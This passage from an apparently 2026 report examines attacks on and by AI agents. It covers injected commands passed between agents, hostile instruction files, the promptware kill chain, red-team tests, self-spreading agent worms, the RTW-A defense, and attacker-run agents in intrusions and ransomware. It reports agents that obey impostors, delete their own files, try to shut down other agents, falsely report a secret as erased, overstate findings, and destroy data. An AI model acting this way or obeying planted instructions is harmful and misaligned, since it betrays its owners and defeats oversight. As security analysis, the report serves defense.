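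An earlier version of the paper gives very different figures. It covers 17 models, of which 41.2% ran the command when it arrived directly, 52.9% when it came from a document and 82.4% when it came from another agent. One model resisted every attack. The later version covers a different list of models and tests six prompts, where the earlier one describes a single malicious command. The extra prompts gave each model more chances to fail, which probably explains much of the increase in success rates. Direct injection also moved from the least successful method to the second most successful. The most reliable finding is that requests from another agent worked on the most models in both versions.

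Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker security rules to other agents than to people. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because the tests differed in more than who sent the command. In the direct and document tests, the command came with manipulative text urging the model to run it, and that text may itself have made the model more likely to refuse. In the peer test, the second agent received the command alone. Its standing instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so it was set up to carry out their requests. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a person to send the same bare command to the same agent.

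The researchers also repeated the tests on three of the models with a much narrower tool, intended only for checking network connections. The direct and document attacks still succeeded on all three. The peer attack failed because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest of the message. When the researchers switched to a tool with more powerful options, the peer attack worked again on all three. A narrow tool can therefore protect an agent that would otherwise comply, but only if the tool's options are also limited.

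### Whether the results apply to real products

The agents in this experiment had much less protection than most commercial ones. Their standing instructions contained only a brief request to work "efficiently and securely". Nobody had to approve their commands, and no second model reviewed them. The researchers left out such safeguards to test whether the models were safe enough by themselves. The study is good evidence that they were not, but it can't show how often the same attack would succeed against Claude Code or Codex with the standard protections on.

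The laboratory setup may be a better guide to products with fewer safeguards. OpenClaw's defaults, with no approval prompts and no sandbox, are fairly close to it. Users who turn off permission prompts in other agents bring those agents closer to it.

The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones vary widely in how well they resist injected instructions. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing agents, scored models on a task with a malicious email. GPT-5 scored 30, the most AgentAudit allows after a critical failure, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored more than 90. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) identified 132 tasks in which attackers had compromised an agent running GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the attack in 119 of them.

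Both of these tests used instructions planted in content, so they don't show whether newer models are also more careful with requests from other agents. One result suggests they may not be. On legal tasks, Opus 4.6 resisted most openly harmful instructions, but it resisted far less often when the instruction looked like an ordinary step in the work, as requests from other agents usually do.

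## Agents turned against their owners

An outsider who hijacks an agent can use whatever rights its owner gave it, often without exploiting flaws in its software. Lupinacci and colleagues got most of the models they tested to install malware by planting a command in a document. Similar attacks have worked on commercial products, and in October 2026 a security company reported detecting such an attack on a customer's computer.

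### How hostile text reaches an agent

Almost anything an agent reads can contain an attacker's instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 attacks on language-model products from February 2023 to January 2026. The hostile text arrived in web pages, emails, calendar invitations, chat messages, bug reports, an online sales form and pictures with hidden words. In one demonstration, a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to operate household devices and stream video of its user. In another, an attacker only had to share a document with someone at a company to extract data through the company's Gemini assistant. A single planted page can compromise every agent that reads it, so an attacker can reach more victims without doing more work.

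Agents give some text more authority than they give a web page or an invoice. Many agents load project instruction files, in which owners describe how they want work in a particular folder done, and the model treats these files as standing orders. Add-ons, often called skills, also come with written instructions and sometimes with code. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone can publish an add-on for OpenClaw on its public marketplace, which scans for malware but doesn't require human review. An attacker who gets text into an instruction file or an add-on doesn't have to get the model to obey text it sees as a stranger's.

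Attacks through messages are the hardest to block, because answering messages is often the agent's job. An assistant in a group chat reads messages from every member and from other members' agents.

The resulting actions look like the owner's own to both the operating system and online services. Brodt and colleagues point out that a hijacked email assistant can write from the victim's address in the victim's style, so recipients can't tell its messages from the victim's. Security software that watches for unfamiliar programs misses the hijacked agent because it is a familiar program doing roughly what it does every day. To work out what happened, an investigator would need the framework's record of what the model had read before each action.

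### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes an attack through an instruction file. The company, which monitors AI agents for its customers, found the file in one customer's Downloads folder. A programming agent working in that folder followed the file's instructions and tried to install a software package already known to be malicious.

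Forever's monitoring stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, therefore goes further than the company's own account.

The location matters because browsers save files in the Downloads folder, while agents look for instructions in whatever folder they start in. Forever showed that a web page can put a file there without the user clicking anything. But the company could not determine how this file had arrived, so a web page is only a possible explanation.

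VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) relays Forever's report that about half of its customers had started a programming agent in the Downloads folder, and that Claude Code alone had run more than 1,300 sessions there. In the company's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in over 90% of attempts, and a similar file hijacked Claude Code. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) cautions that the report is partly an advertisement and that nobody has independently checked the numbers. One intercepted attempt is also little evidence of how common such attacks are.

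Forever argues that nobody can simply patch the problem, because the agents are obeying instruction files as designed. That seems too pessimistic about this route. A framework could refuse to load instructions from a folder that browsers write to, or ask the user first. Neither measure would help with a project folder that the user trusts and an attacker has altered.

### The promptware kill chain

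Security analysts often divide an intrusion into a sequence of stages called a kill chain, because defenders who miss one stage can still stop the attacker at the next. The defense company Lockheed Martin published a well-known version in 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapt the idea to hijacked language models. They use "promptware" to mean text, image or audio prompts that behave like malware by misusing an application's permissions and functions.

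Their chain has seven stages. The last column counts how many of the 36 attacks included each stage, tallied from the paper's detailed list:

| Stage | In an ordinary intrusion | In promptware | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker gets into a machine | Hostile text gets into the model's prompt | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker gains further rights | The text gets the model past its refusals or other limits | 33 |
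| Reconnaissance | The attacker studies the target | The text has the model look for files and tools within reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The malware survives a restart | The text stays somewhere the model will read it again | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | The application keeps fetching new instructions | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attacker reaches other machines | The text reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
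| Actions on objective | The attacker steals or damages something | The hijacked application does so | 36 |

The most useful idea the paper takes from malware analysis is that defenders who can't keep out all hostile text should also make it hard for the text that gets in to remain, spread or trigger a harmful action. Brodt and colleagues found that researchers had put much more work into the first two stages than into lateral movement or remote control.

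The researchers also argue that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No attack in any of these years had more than five. But the researchers chose prominent cases, and most of these were demonstrations by security specialists, who have good reason to show how far an attack can go. One exception was the attack on Freysa, an agent guarding a cryptocurrency wallet in a public contest, which a participant persuaded to hand over about $47,000 in November 2024. The figures are therefore better evidence that attacks with many stages are possible than that criminals use them.

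The comparison with malware is weakest for privilege escalation. On an ordinary computer, this means gaining rights that the operating system had withheld. In promptware, it mostly means getting the model to do something it could already do but would normally refuse. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Overcoming the model's refusals doesn't give a read-only agent write access, and an agent with administrator rights already has all the rights it could gain from the operating system.

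Reconnaissance also fits the classic chain poorly, because promptware does it after the break-in, if at all, rather than before. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip or merge stages and that the chain is an aid to thinking, not a strict classification. With only one case of reconnaissance and two of remote control, it is perhaps better to treat those stages as things to watch for than as normal parts of an attack.

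Promptware is also less predictable than ordinary malware, because a model may follow a hostile prompt once and refuse it the next time. In several of the 36 attacks, this unreliability mattered only at the start, because the prompt got the agent to run conventional malware, which carried out the rest of the attack.

### What strangers got from six agents

Brodt and colleagues describe attacks planned around a particular weakness. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead let twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying whatever they liked on a group of running agents.

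The six agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine. They had email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord, where they could talk to their owners, other people and one another. They could run any command, some of them with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own standing instructions. Four agents, including Ash and Jarvis, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6.

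Strangers obtained a lot of information just by asking. The agents Doug and Mira carried out most of the file operations requested by a researcher with no authority over them. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's mail, but revealed the number when asked for the whole email. The owner in that test was fictional, and the researchers had planted the data.

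Some testers gained control as well. One changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash detected that the account had not changed and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory and instruction files, and gave the impostor administrative access. Another tester persuaded Ash to adopt a set of community rules that the tester could keep editing. Ash followed later versions of the rules by removing people from the chat server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the rules with another agent without being told to.

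Other failures did damage without giving the stranger anything useful. The agent Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret, then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox.

The agents also turned down many requests. One refused to send other agents a malicious announcement, even when the tester disguised it or claimed special authority. Another refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, although it was technically able to and the tester argued at length that its access was meant for this.

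Doug and Mira both correctly rejected a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Shapira and colleagues are not very impressed, because the two agents checked the story by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and took its reassurance as proof. The same check would have failed if the account really had been stolen.

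When a researcher separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both used the same model. Doug later warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests. Agents that readily trust each other can therefore spread caution as well as harmful instructions.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures could happen, not to measure how often they do. They did not record every failed attempt or try every attack on both models, so their results can't be used to rank Kimi against Claude. The agents were also early prototypes with unusually few restrictions. But the setup was safer than many real ones in one respect, because the virtual machines kept the agents away from anyone's personal computer.

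### Worms that spread through messages

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine or agent to another. In 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a prompt that made email assistants copy it into the messages they sent. Two studies from 2026 demonstrated similar worms in general-purpose agents that have memory and host privileges. These worms spread by getting each agent to store hostile text and pass it on, rather than by breaking into machines through software flaws.

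Zhang, Wei and colleagues, at Peking University and elsewhere, tested their worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. They ran 2,250 trials with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the worm's text in its own instructions, carried out the harmful order after a restart, and passed the text on. This happened in 63% of trials, with large differences between models:

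| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Ash runs on Kimi, the most resistant of the five models. A model that does comparatively well against a standardized attack can evidently still fail against a patient person who changes approach.

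The worm's success rate also varied by route, from 82% of trials when it arrived as an add-on to 55% when another agent sent the text directly and 51% when it came from a web page. As an add-on, it infected an average of 4.8 agents in a chain, which the researchers capped at five. Text sent directly infected an average of 3.0 because each agent reworded it and made the instructions vaguer, whereas add-ons and web pages don't change as agents recommend them to one another.

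In 90 further trials, no agent had removed the text from its instructions after five restarts. Some agents refused to carry out the harmful order but still infected other agents, so their owners might have noticed nothing wrong.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues also estimated how far such a worm could spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, using a standard model of epidemics. In this model, the share of agents infected in the long run is

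1 − ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(1 + k × s)

where *c* is the share of infections that owners clean up in each round of contacts, *k* is the number of other agents each one meets per round, and *s* is the worm's success rate. With five contacts, Kimi's 40% success rate and 5% of infections cleaned up, the result is about 95%. Even if owners clean up half the infections each round, between 37% and 58% of agents remain infected, depending on the model.

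These alarming numbers depend heavily on the assumption of five contacts per round. With one contact per round and half the infections cleaned up, the same calculation shows the worm dying out for all five language models. It also assumes that agents mix evenly and all run the same language model. Most companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had not even linked their own agents. The laboratory results are good evidence that the worm can spread, but the projection mainly shows what would happen in a much more connected world.

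### Crossing between frameworks

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three open-source frameworks, which they did not name while the developers worked on fixes. Their worm spread through a chain of three agents in each framework, and through a chain that crossed from one framework to another. After the first message, it spread without human action when the agents ran scheduled tasks, so its speed depended mostly on how often those tasks ran.

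Infected agents did more than copy the text. In one test, an infected agent with few rights sent the text to an agent that could run commands, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions. In another, an infected agent sent out private files from its workspace.

Both language models in this study, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time. This is weaker evidence than the 2,250 trials on OpenClaw, because Zha and Wang leave detailed measurements to a later version of the paper. Both models are also old and fairly small, so the result is little evidence of how the strongest current models would behave.

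Zha and Wang tested whether removing permissions would stop the worm. An agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but couldn't infect others, while one that couldn't write files could pass the worm on but didn't remain infected. Removing both permissions stopped the worm, but it also prevented agents from doing most of the work people want them for.

### A defense based on what the agent has read

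Zha and Wang's worm works only if three events happen in order: an agent saves hostile text, the text later returns to a model's prompt, and the model then takes a risky action. Ordinary permission checks allow all three because each can look harmless. In RTW-A, the defense Zha and Wang propose, the agent framework tracks text and its source from the moment an agent stores it, and interrupts the sequence.

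It does this in four ways:

1. Agents cannot change the files that hold their core instructions. Only an administrator can.
2. The framework marks text from outsiders as untrusted, along with anything the model writes after reading it. It won't load a marked file into the prompt of an agent that can still take risky actions.
3. Long-term memory accepts only short structured entries that pass fixed checks, and the model can't approve its own entries.
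4. After an agent has unavoidably read something from outside, such as an email, the framework blocks risky actions or requires approval for them.

The main attraction of the design is that the model doesn't have to recognize an attack. Zha and Wang also prove that no worm of this kind can complete its cycle if the defense works as described. They assume that every relevant read and action goes through the framework, that the marks on files never get lost, and that the model can't remove them. A program that opens files outside the framework would break the first assumption.

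In the tests, RTW-A blocked every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated, and the agents could still read files, update their memory and send authorized messages. But the researchers tested it on only one of the three frameworks and have published no figures for how much it slows an agent down. An attacker who knows about the defense might also look for gaps that tests against the original worm did not reveal.

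RTW-A could place a considerable burden on users. If the bookkeeper's agent reads a supplier's email and then tries to reply, RTW-A has to treat the reply as risky. A person can approve it, but Claude Code's users approve nearly every request they see. The proof covers only actions the framework blocks, so it does not apply when a tired user approves the wrong one.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues found that OpenClaw's existing sandbox stopped their worm completely, but the controls needed to break the worm's cycle were not turned on in any of the public configurations they examined.

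### The theft from Binance

The largest recent theft involving a hijacked AI tool was from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026), the analysis company TRM calculated that the attackers moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance's wallets, most of it in about 20 minutes, and TRM called it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Binance said that it and its partners had frozen roughly $3 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

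The preparation for the Binance theft took much longer than the theft itself. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) summarizes Binance's account of an intrusion that lasted months. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers used a sham interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) also reports the use of interviews and the internal tool. According to EconoTimes, the AI tool helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

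Apart from the hijacked AI tool, the steps in these accounts were conventional. Attackers were using fake recruiters and tampered downloads long before anyone had an AI agent. TRM also saw several similarities to earlier thefts linked to North Korea, including the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

Still, one new step can matter a lot if it gets the attackers from an ordinary employee's computer to the people who handle the wallets. It is hard to say whether they would have reached those people without the tool. Binance's account also comes from the victim, which has a stake in how people divide the blame.

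How other companies should defend such a tool depends on how an attacker gains control of it. If the attacker plants text for the tool to read, a defense that tracks untrusted text might help. If the attacker has already taken over an employee's account, they can ask the tool for what they want. Those requests look like ordinary ones from an authorized user, so only limits on what that user can access through the tool would stop it from helping.

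## Agents that attackers run

The thieves at Binance took advantage of an AI tool that belonged to their victim. Other attackers run their own agents and choose how much of an attack to leave to the agent.

### Autonomy as a share of decisions

Security companies call many of these attacks "autonomous", but they use the word for attacks with very different levels of human involvement. A more exact measure is the share of an attack's decisions that the agent makes without a person. If an attack involves 200 decisions about what to do next and a person makes ten of them, its autonomy is 95%. An approval counts as a person's decision, even if the person barely read the request.

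The result depends on what counts as one decision, since a search through fifty folders could be one choice or fifty. It also gives every decision equal weight. The person's ten might include whom to attack and what to steal, while the agent's 190 might mostly be about which folder to open next.

None of the companies that reported the attacks below published such a count. They gave only partial substitutes, such as the share of the work an agent did or the speed of its commands.

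### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

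The attackers built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Each task looked legitimate by itself, so checking tasks one at a time would have revealed little, as with the bookkeeping firm's three agents.

Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. It tested stolen credentials to learn what each one gave access to, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the step from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final selection of data to take.

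These approvals took little time. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on the review. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database's contents, and a person took five to 20 minutes to approve what to keep.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in this campaign. Claude may have made an even larger share of the decisions, because an agent chooses its next step after every tool call and the campaign involved thousands of requests. But the people running it still made the decisions that could have stopped an intrusion or changed its purpose.

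They also had to check Claude's findings, which it often overstated. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although models have improved a great deal since then.

This account warrants caution because Anthropic is the only source, names no victims, and published none of the technical traces that other defenders could look for on their own networks. Some outside security researchers complained about this at the time. Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't publish the calculation. A high request rate shows that software was sending the requests, but doesn't distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed work done elsewhere.

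Anthropic has conflicting interests. The campaign was an embarrassing misuse of its product, but it also advertised what the product could do, and the report recommends AI for defense. These interests don't make it likely that Anthropic invented the campaign, but the percentage is the least certain part of its account.

### The attacks reported in 2026

More companies reported attackers' agents in 2026, with very uneven results:

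| Attack | What people are known to have decided | What the agent decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal database, May | Nothing on record | Which credentials to use and what to copy | Data stolen |
| Ransomware, reported in July | Nothing on record | How to search, fix errors and destroy data | Data destroyed |
| Company network, reported in September | To write a security audit and demand a ransom | How to get from one system to the next | Administrator and cloud credentials stolen |
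| More than 10 campaigns, July to September | The goal, the way in and the main strategy | How to explore, gain rights and spread | Networks compromised |
| Thai finance ministry, July | Which folder to search | How to carry out the search | Files catalogued, no sign of theft |
| Over 460 targets, reported in July | The agent's initial task, and all the manual attacks | Which software and systems to attack | The agent's attempts failed |
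| Instructions caught by a decoy, summer | The goal and the limits | Nothing observed | No attack observed |

In both cases, the investigators saw what the agent did on the victim's side but not the instructions it had received, so "nothing on record" doesn't mean that people decided nothing.

### Theft and destruction

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The attacker broke into a data-analysis tool exposed to the internet and found two cloud credentials. The attacker used these to get a key for a second server, then copied an internal database from that server in less than two minutes. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the published timeline runs to about 69 minutes. A person could have stepped in during the 48-minute pause before the attacker used the stolen credentials.

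Sysdig never saw the agent and inferred its presence from the commands. Many of them used information that earlier commands had just returned. One block of commands began with a note in Chinese, which Clark translates as "See what else we can do." The attacker also requested a table of credentials, and Clark thinks a model guessed that the table existed, based on similar programs. This last argument is weak, because the attacker had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there.

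Clark concedes that a well-written script could produce some of these signs. All the signs together are good circumstantial evidence of an agent, but only for the part of the attack after the initial break-in.

A more destructive case followed in July. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The agent entered through a server used for building AI applications, searched it for credentials, and then attacked a separate company database server. Sysdig recorded more than 600 distinct pieces of code. When one login failed, the agent worked out and issued a fix within 31 seconds.

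The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted entire databases. The agent displayed the encryption key once but didn't save or send it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

The ransom note may not have had a usable payment address either. Its Bitcoin address is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, so Clark can't rule out that it belonged to the attacker. The agent's code contained a comment that the data had already been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

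The phrase "from start to finish" is probably too strong. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator password, and Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from. The operator may have supplied it and chosen the victim. Clark also mentions text planted for the agent to read, which suggests that the first server was one of Sysdig's decoys. Sysdig is the only first-hand source for both this attack and the one in May.

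The attacker's role is clearer in a breach that Cruz, Bareil and colleagues investigated for Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Their report, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (2026), describes a human attacker who ran several agents in parallel. The agents shared information through files. They mapped the victim's network, searched its code, and obtained administrator credentials and the keys to its cloud AI services. On the attacker's orders, they also left the victim an 80-page audit of its security.

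All this took less than 10 hours. Cruz and colleagues estimate that human operators would have needed about two weeks, but this is an expert judgment, since nobody ran the same attack by hand. They found no previously unknown software flaws or exceptional skill behind the attack, and attribute its effect to efficiency. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, the attacker also tried to plant backdoors in the company's systems, but an ordinary safeguard, rules against unreviewed changes to the company's code, blocked the attempt.

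During the ransom negotiations, the attacker said they had used advanced models and agent frameworks. An extortionist has a reason to sound formidable, but the investigators also found scripts that they were confident a model had written, and the files that the agents used to share information.

### A person sets the goal

In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) describe a larger group of campaigns that they tracked for Unit 42. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the findings as more than 10 campaigns between July and September, against targets ranging from governments to farms and schools. Each began with a conventional break-in through a vulnerable web application. People provided this access, set the goal and made the strategic choices, such as telling the agent to go after a payment system. The agents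 explored the network, collected credentials, gained further privileges and moved to other machines.

The agents could keep going after failures without new orders. One tried five ways to gain higher privileges, one after another. Another ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days, and a third campaign involved more than 8,000 commands in 12 days.

Unit 42 also found that the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when an agent was. This difference helps identify who is sending the commands, but it doesn't measure autonomy, since a simple script that makes no choices can be just as fast. Counting commands also exaggerates how much the agent decided, because one order from a person to target the payment system may determine the purpose of the next several hundred commands.

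The label "autonomous" can obscure the human role. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) uses the word in its title, but EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) describes the same campaign as 25 operations that human operators ran in August and September against at least 19 organizations. The operators gained unauthorized access or retrieved data at 10 of them.

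### The ministry's files

In July 2026, an attacker left three folders on a server in Hong Kong open to the internet. They contained 585 files, including stolen credentials, attack code and records of an AI agent's work inside Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The security company Hunt.io found the folders and investigated with the journalist and security researcher Bob Diachenko. Their report, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), concludes that the agent carried out much of the operation.

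The agent was Hermes, an open-source program from the AI company Nous Research, and the attacker had turned off its approval prompts. The agent looked for ways to gain more rights on the ministry's machines. It also catalogued a folder of documents linked to the office of the ministry's top civil servant, which included personnel records going back to 2012.

The investigators found no evidence that the attacker copied these files out of the network. They could not tell how the attacker first got in, as The Record also notes. The ministry has not confirmed a breach, according to PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised*. But Thailand's national cybersecurity authorities acknowledged receiving the warning, and the files contained detailed information about the ministry's internal systems.

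The logs indicate that the attacker told Hermes to search that particular folder, so turning off the prompts didn't mean that the agent chose its own work. The published analysis covers only five logs of the agent's actions, which are good evidence that the attacker used Hermes inside the network but too few to show how much of the operation the agent carried out.

### High autonomy and no break-ins

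A careless file share also exposed the campaign that came closest to running without a person. Unit 42 traced it to a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Hermes with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and sent the agent orders through a messaging app. The hacker attacked over 460 targets, partly through the agent and partly by hand. Three organizations lost data, and the hacker ran commands on 11 other systems.

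All the confirmed successes came from the manual work. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* points out that the agent compromised nothing.

Unit 42 recovered the record of one of the agent's sessions, from May 7, which contains no instructions from the hacker after the initial task. The agent began with a known flaw in one product, found 84 installations of it, and tried to break in. The attempts failed because the targets lacked the settings the attack needed. The agent then judged the product a poor target, compared ten families of software, and chose a more popular one.

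The new product had 25,209 exposed installations in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, checked the versions of roughly 40, and found three outdated versions. The attack needed a page that accepted files without a login, and the agent couldn't find one on those three systems or on the fifty or so others it scanned.

AI made a larger share of the decisions in this session than in GTG-1002's campaign, where people approved each major escalation. The session failed completely, while the hacker behind it stole data from three organizations by more conventional means. A high degree of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is.

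Unit 42 draws a more worrying conclusion, calling the margin of failure "narrow" because the same attempts would have worked on targets with weaker settings. That is true, and an agent can easily keep looking for such targets. But attackers who rely on known flaws usually fail against properly configured systems. Unit 42 also says that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting analysis in minutes. That seems overstated for a version check on about 40 addresses.

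When the hacker told the agent to start a file server, it exposed the hacker's entire home folder, including the attack logs and target lists. This let Unit 42 document the campaign in unusual detail. The hacker had also tried American models, but OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account probably linked to the campaign.

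### Instructions caught by a decoy

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the security company Symantec captured the full instructions of an attacker's agent in the summer of 2026. Symantec ran a honeypot (a decoy system set up to attract and record attacks) that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators wanted it to run on other people's AI models so that someone else would pay for the computing. When the agent tried to use the decoy as its model, it sent the decoy its instructions.

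The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They covered finding and breaking into vulnerable systems, stealing credentials, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency on victims' computers. If victims removed the infection, the agent was supposed to infect their computers again.

The honeypot did not execute the attacker's tools, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how well it would have done it. The figure of 100,000 is a limit on how long the agent may continue and is little evidence of whether it would achieve anything. The hacker in Unit 42's campaign also had an agent that could work without approval, and that agent never gained access. Symantec is the only first-hand source for the honeypot case.

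### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of how attackers use AI than individual cases, which tend to be dramatic. It analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Anthropic's researchers classified the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, the nonprofit MITRE's public catalog of attackers' methods. The catalog lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims during an intrusion, such as getting in or stealing data. Under each tactic, it lists techniques for achieving that aim. Each technique has an identification number, so investigators at different companies can describe an attack in the same terms. The researchers summarized what each account had done and matched the summaries to the catalog, which gave them 13,873 observations.

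| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from local systems | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defenses | 54.9% |
| Moving to other machines on a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks, and few used it to decide what to do inside a network they had entered. The 55.9% who sought help with collecting data probably include people who only wanted a program to collect it, so Claude did not necessarily take data from victims itself in all of those cases. Lateral movement, in the last row, is much closer to the hands-on work of GTG-1002.

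Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The correlation between an account's score and the number of techniques it used was only 0.27, so technique count accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared).

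GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum. It used 30 techniques, above the median of 16 but about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The researchers conclude that orchestration set it apart. The group had connected the steps so that Claude could carry out long stretches of an intrusion, choosing each action based on the last result. ATT&CK has no ID for this kind of orchestration, so an investigator can use it to record a password theft but not whether a person or an agent decided to commit it.

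The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison relies on one extreme case. The score also includes the model's contribution and the harm done, so a campaign in which Claude did most of the work against government targets would have scored highly however many techniques it used.

The sample of 832 accounts has a serious selection bias because the researchers chose only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. These accounts probably used Claude more heavily than the rest, so the median of 16 techniques may be too high for banned accounts in general. The study also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch and those who never used Claude. Some of the latter run open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so no developer can monitor or ban them.

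The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. But they also saw more activity that normally follows a break-in, which suggests the rise was at least partly real.

### How common these attacks are

The best early estimate of how often attackers use AI agents came from a honeypot run by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. By January 2025, the honeypot had recorded about 8.1 million attack attempts, and Palisade had identified only eight possible AI agents among them, or roughly one in a million.

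Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since. Symantec's honeypot had recorded over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses by October 2026, but Poireault doesn't say how many came from agents. That honeypot also imitated an AI service, which may attract more AI-related attacks than an ordinary server would. Comparing the two honeypots therefore can't show how quickly the problem has grown.

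Hunt.io's search for exposed Hermes control panels returned about 5,900 results in a month. That number is even harder to interpret, because Hermes is a popular general-purpose agent and most of its users are presumably not attackers.

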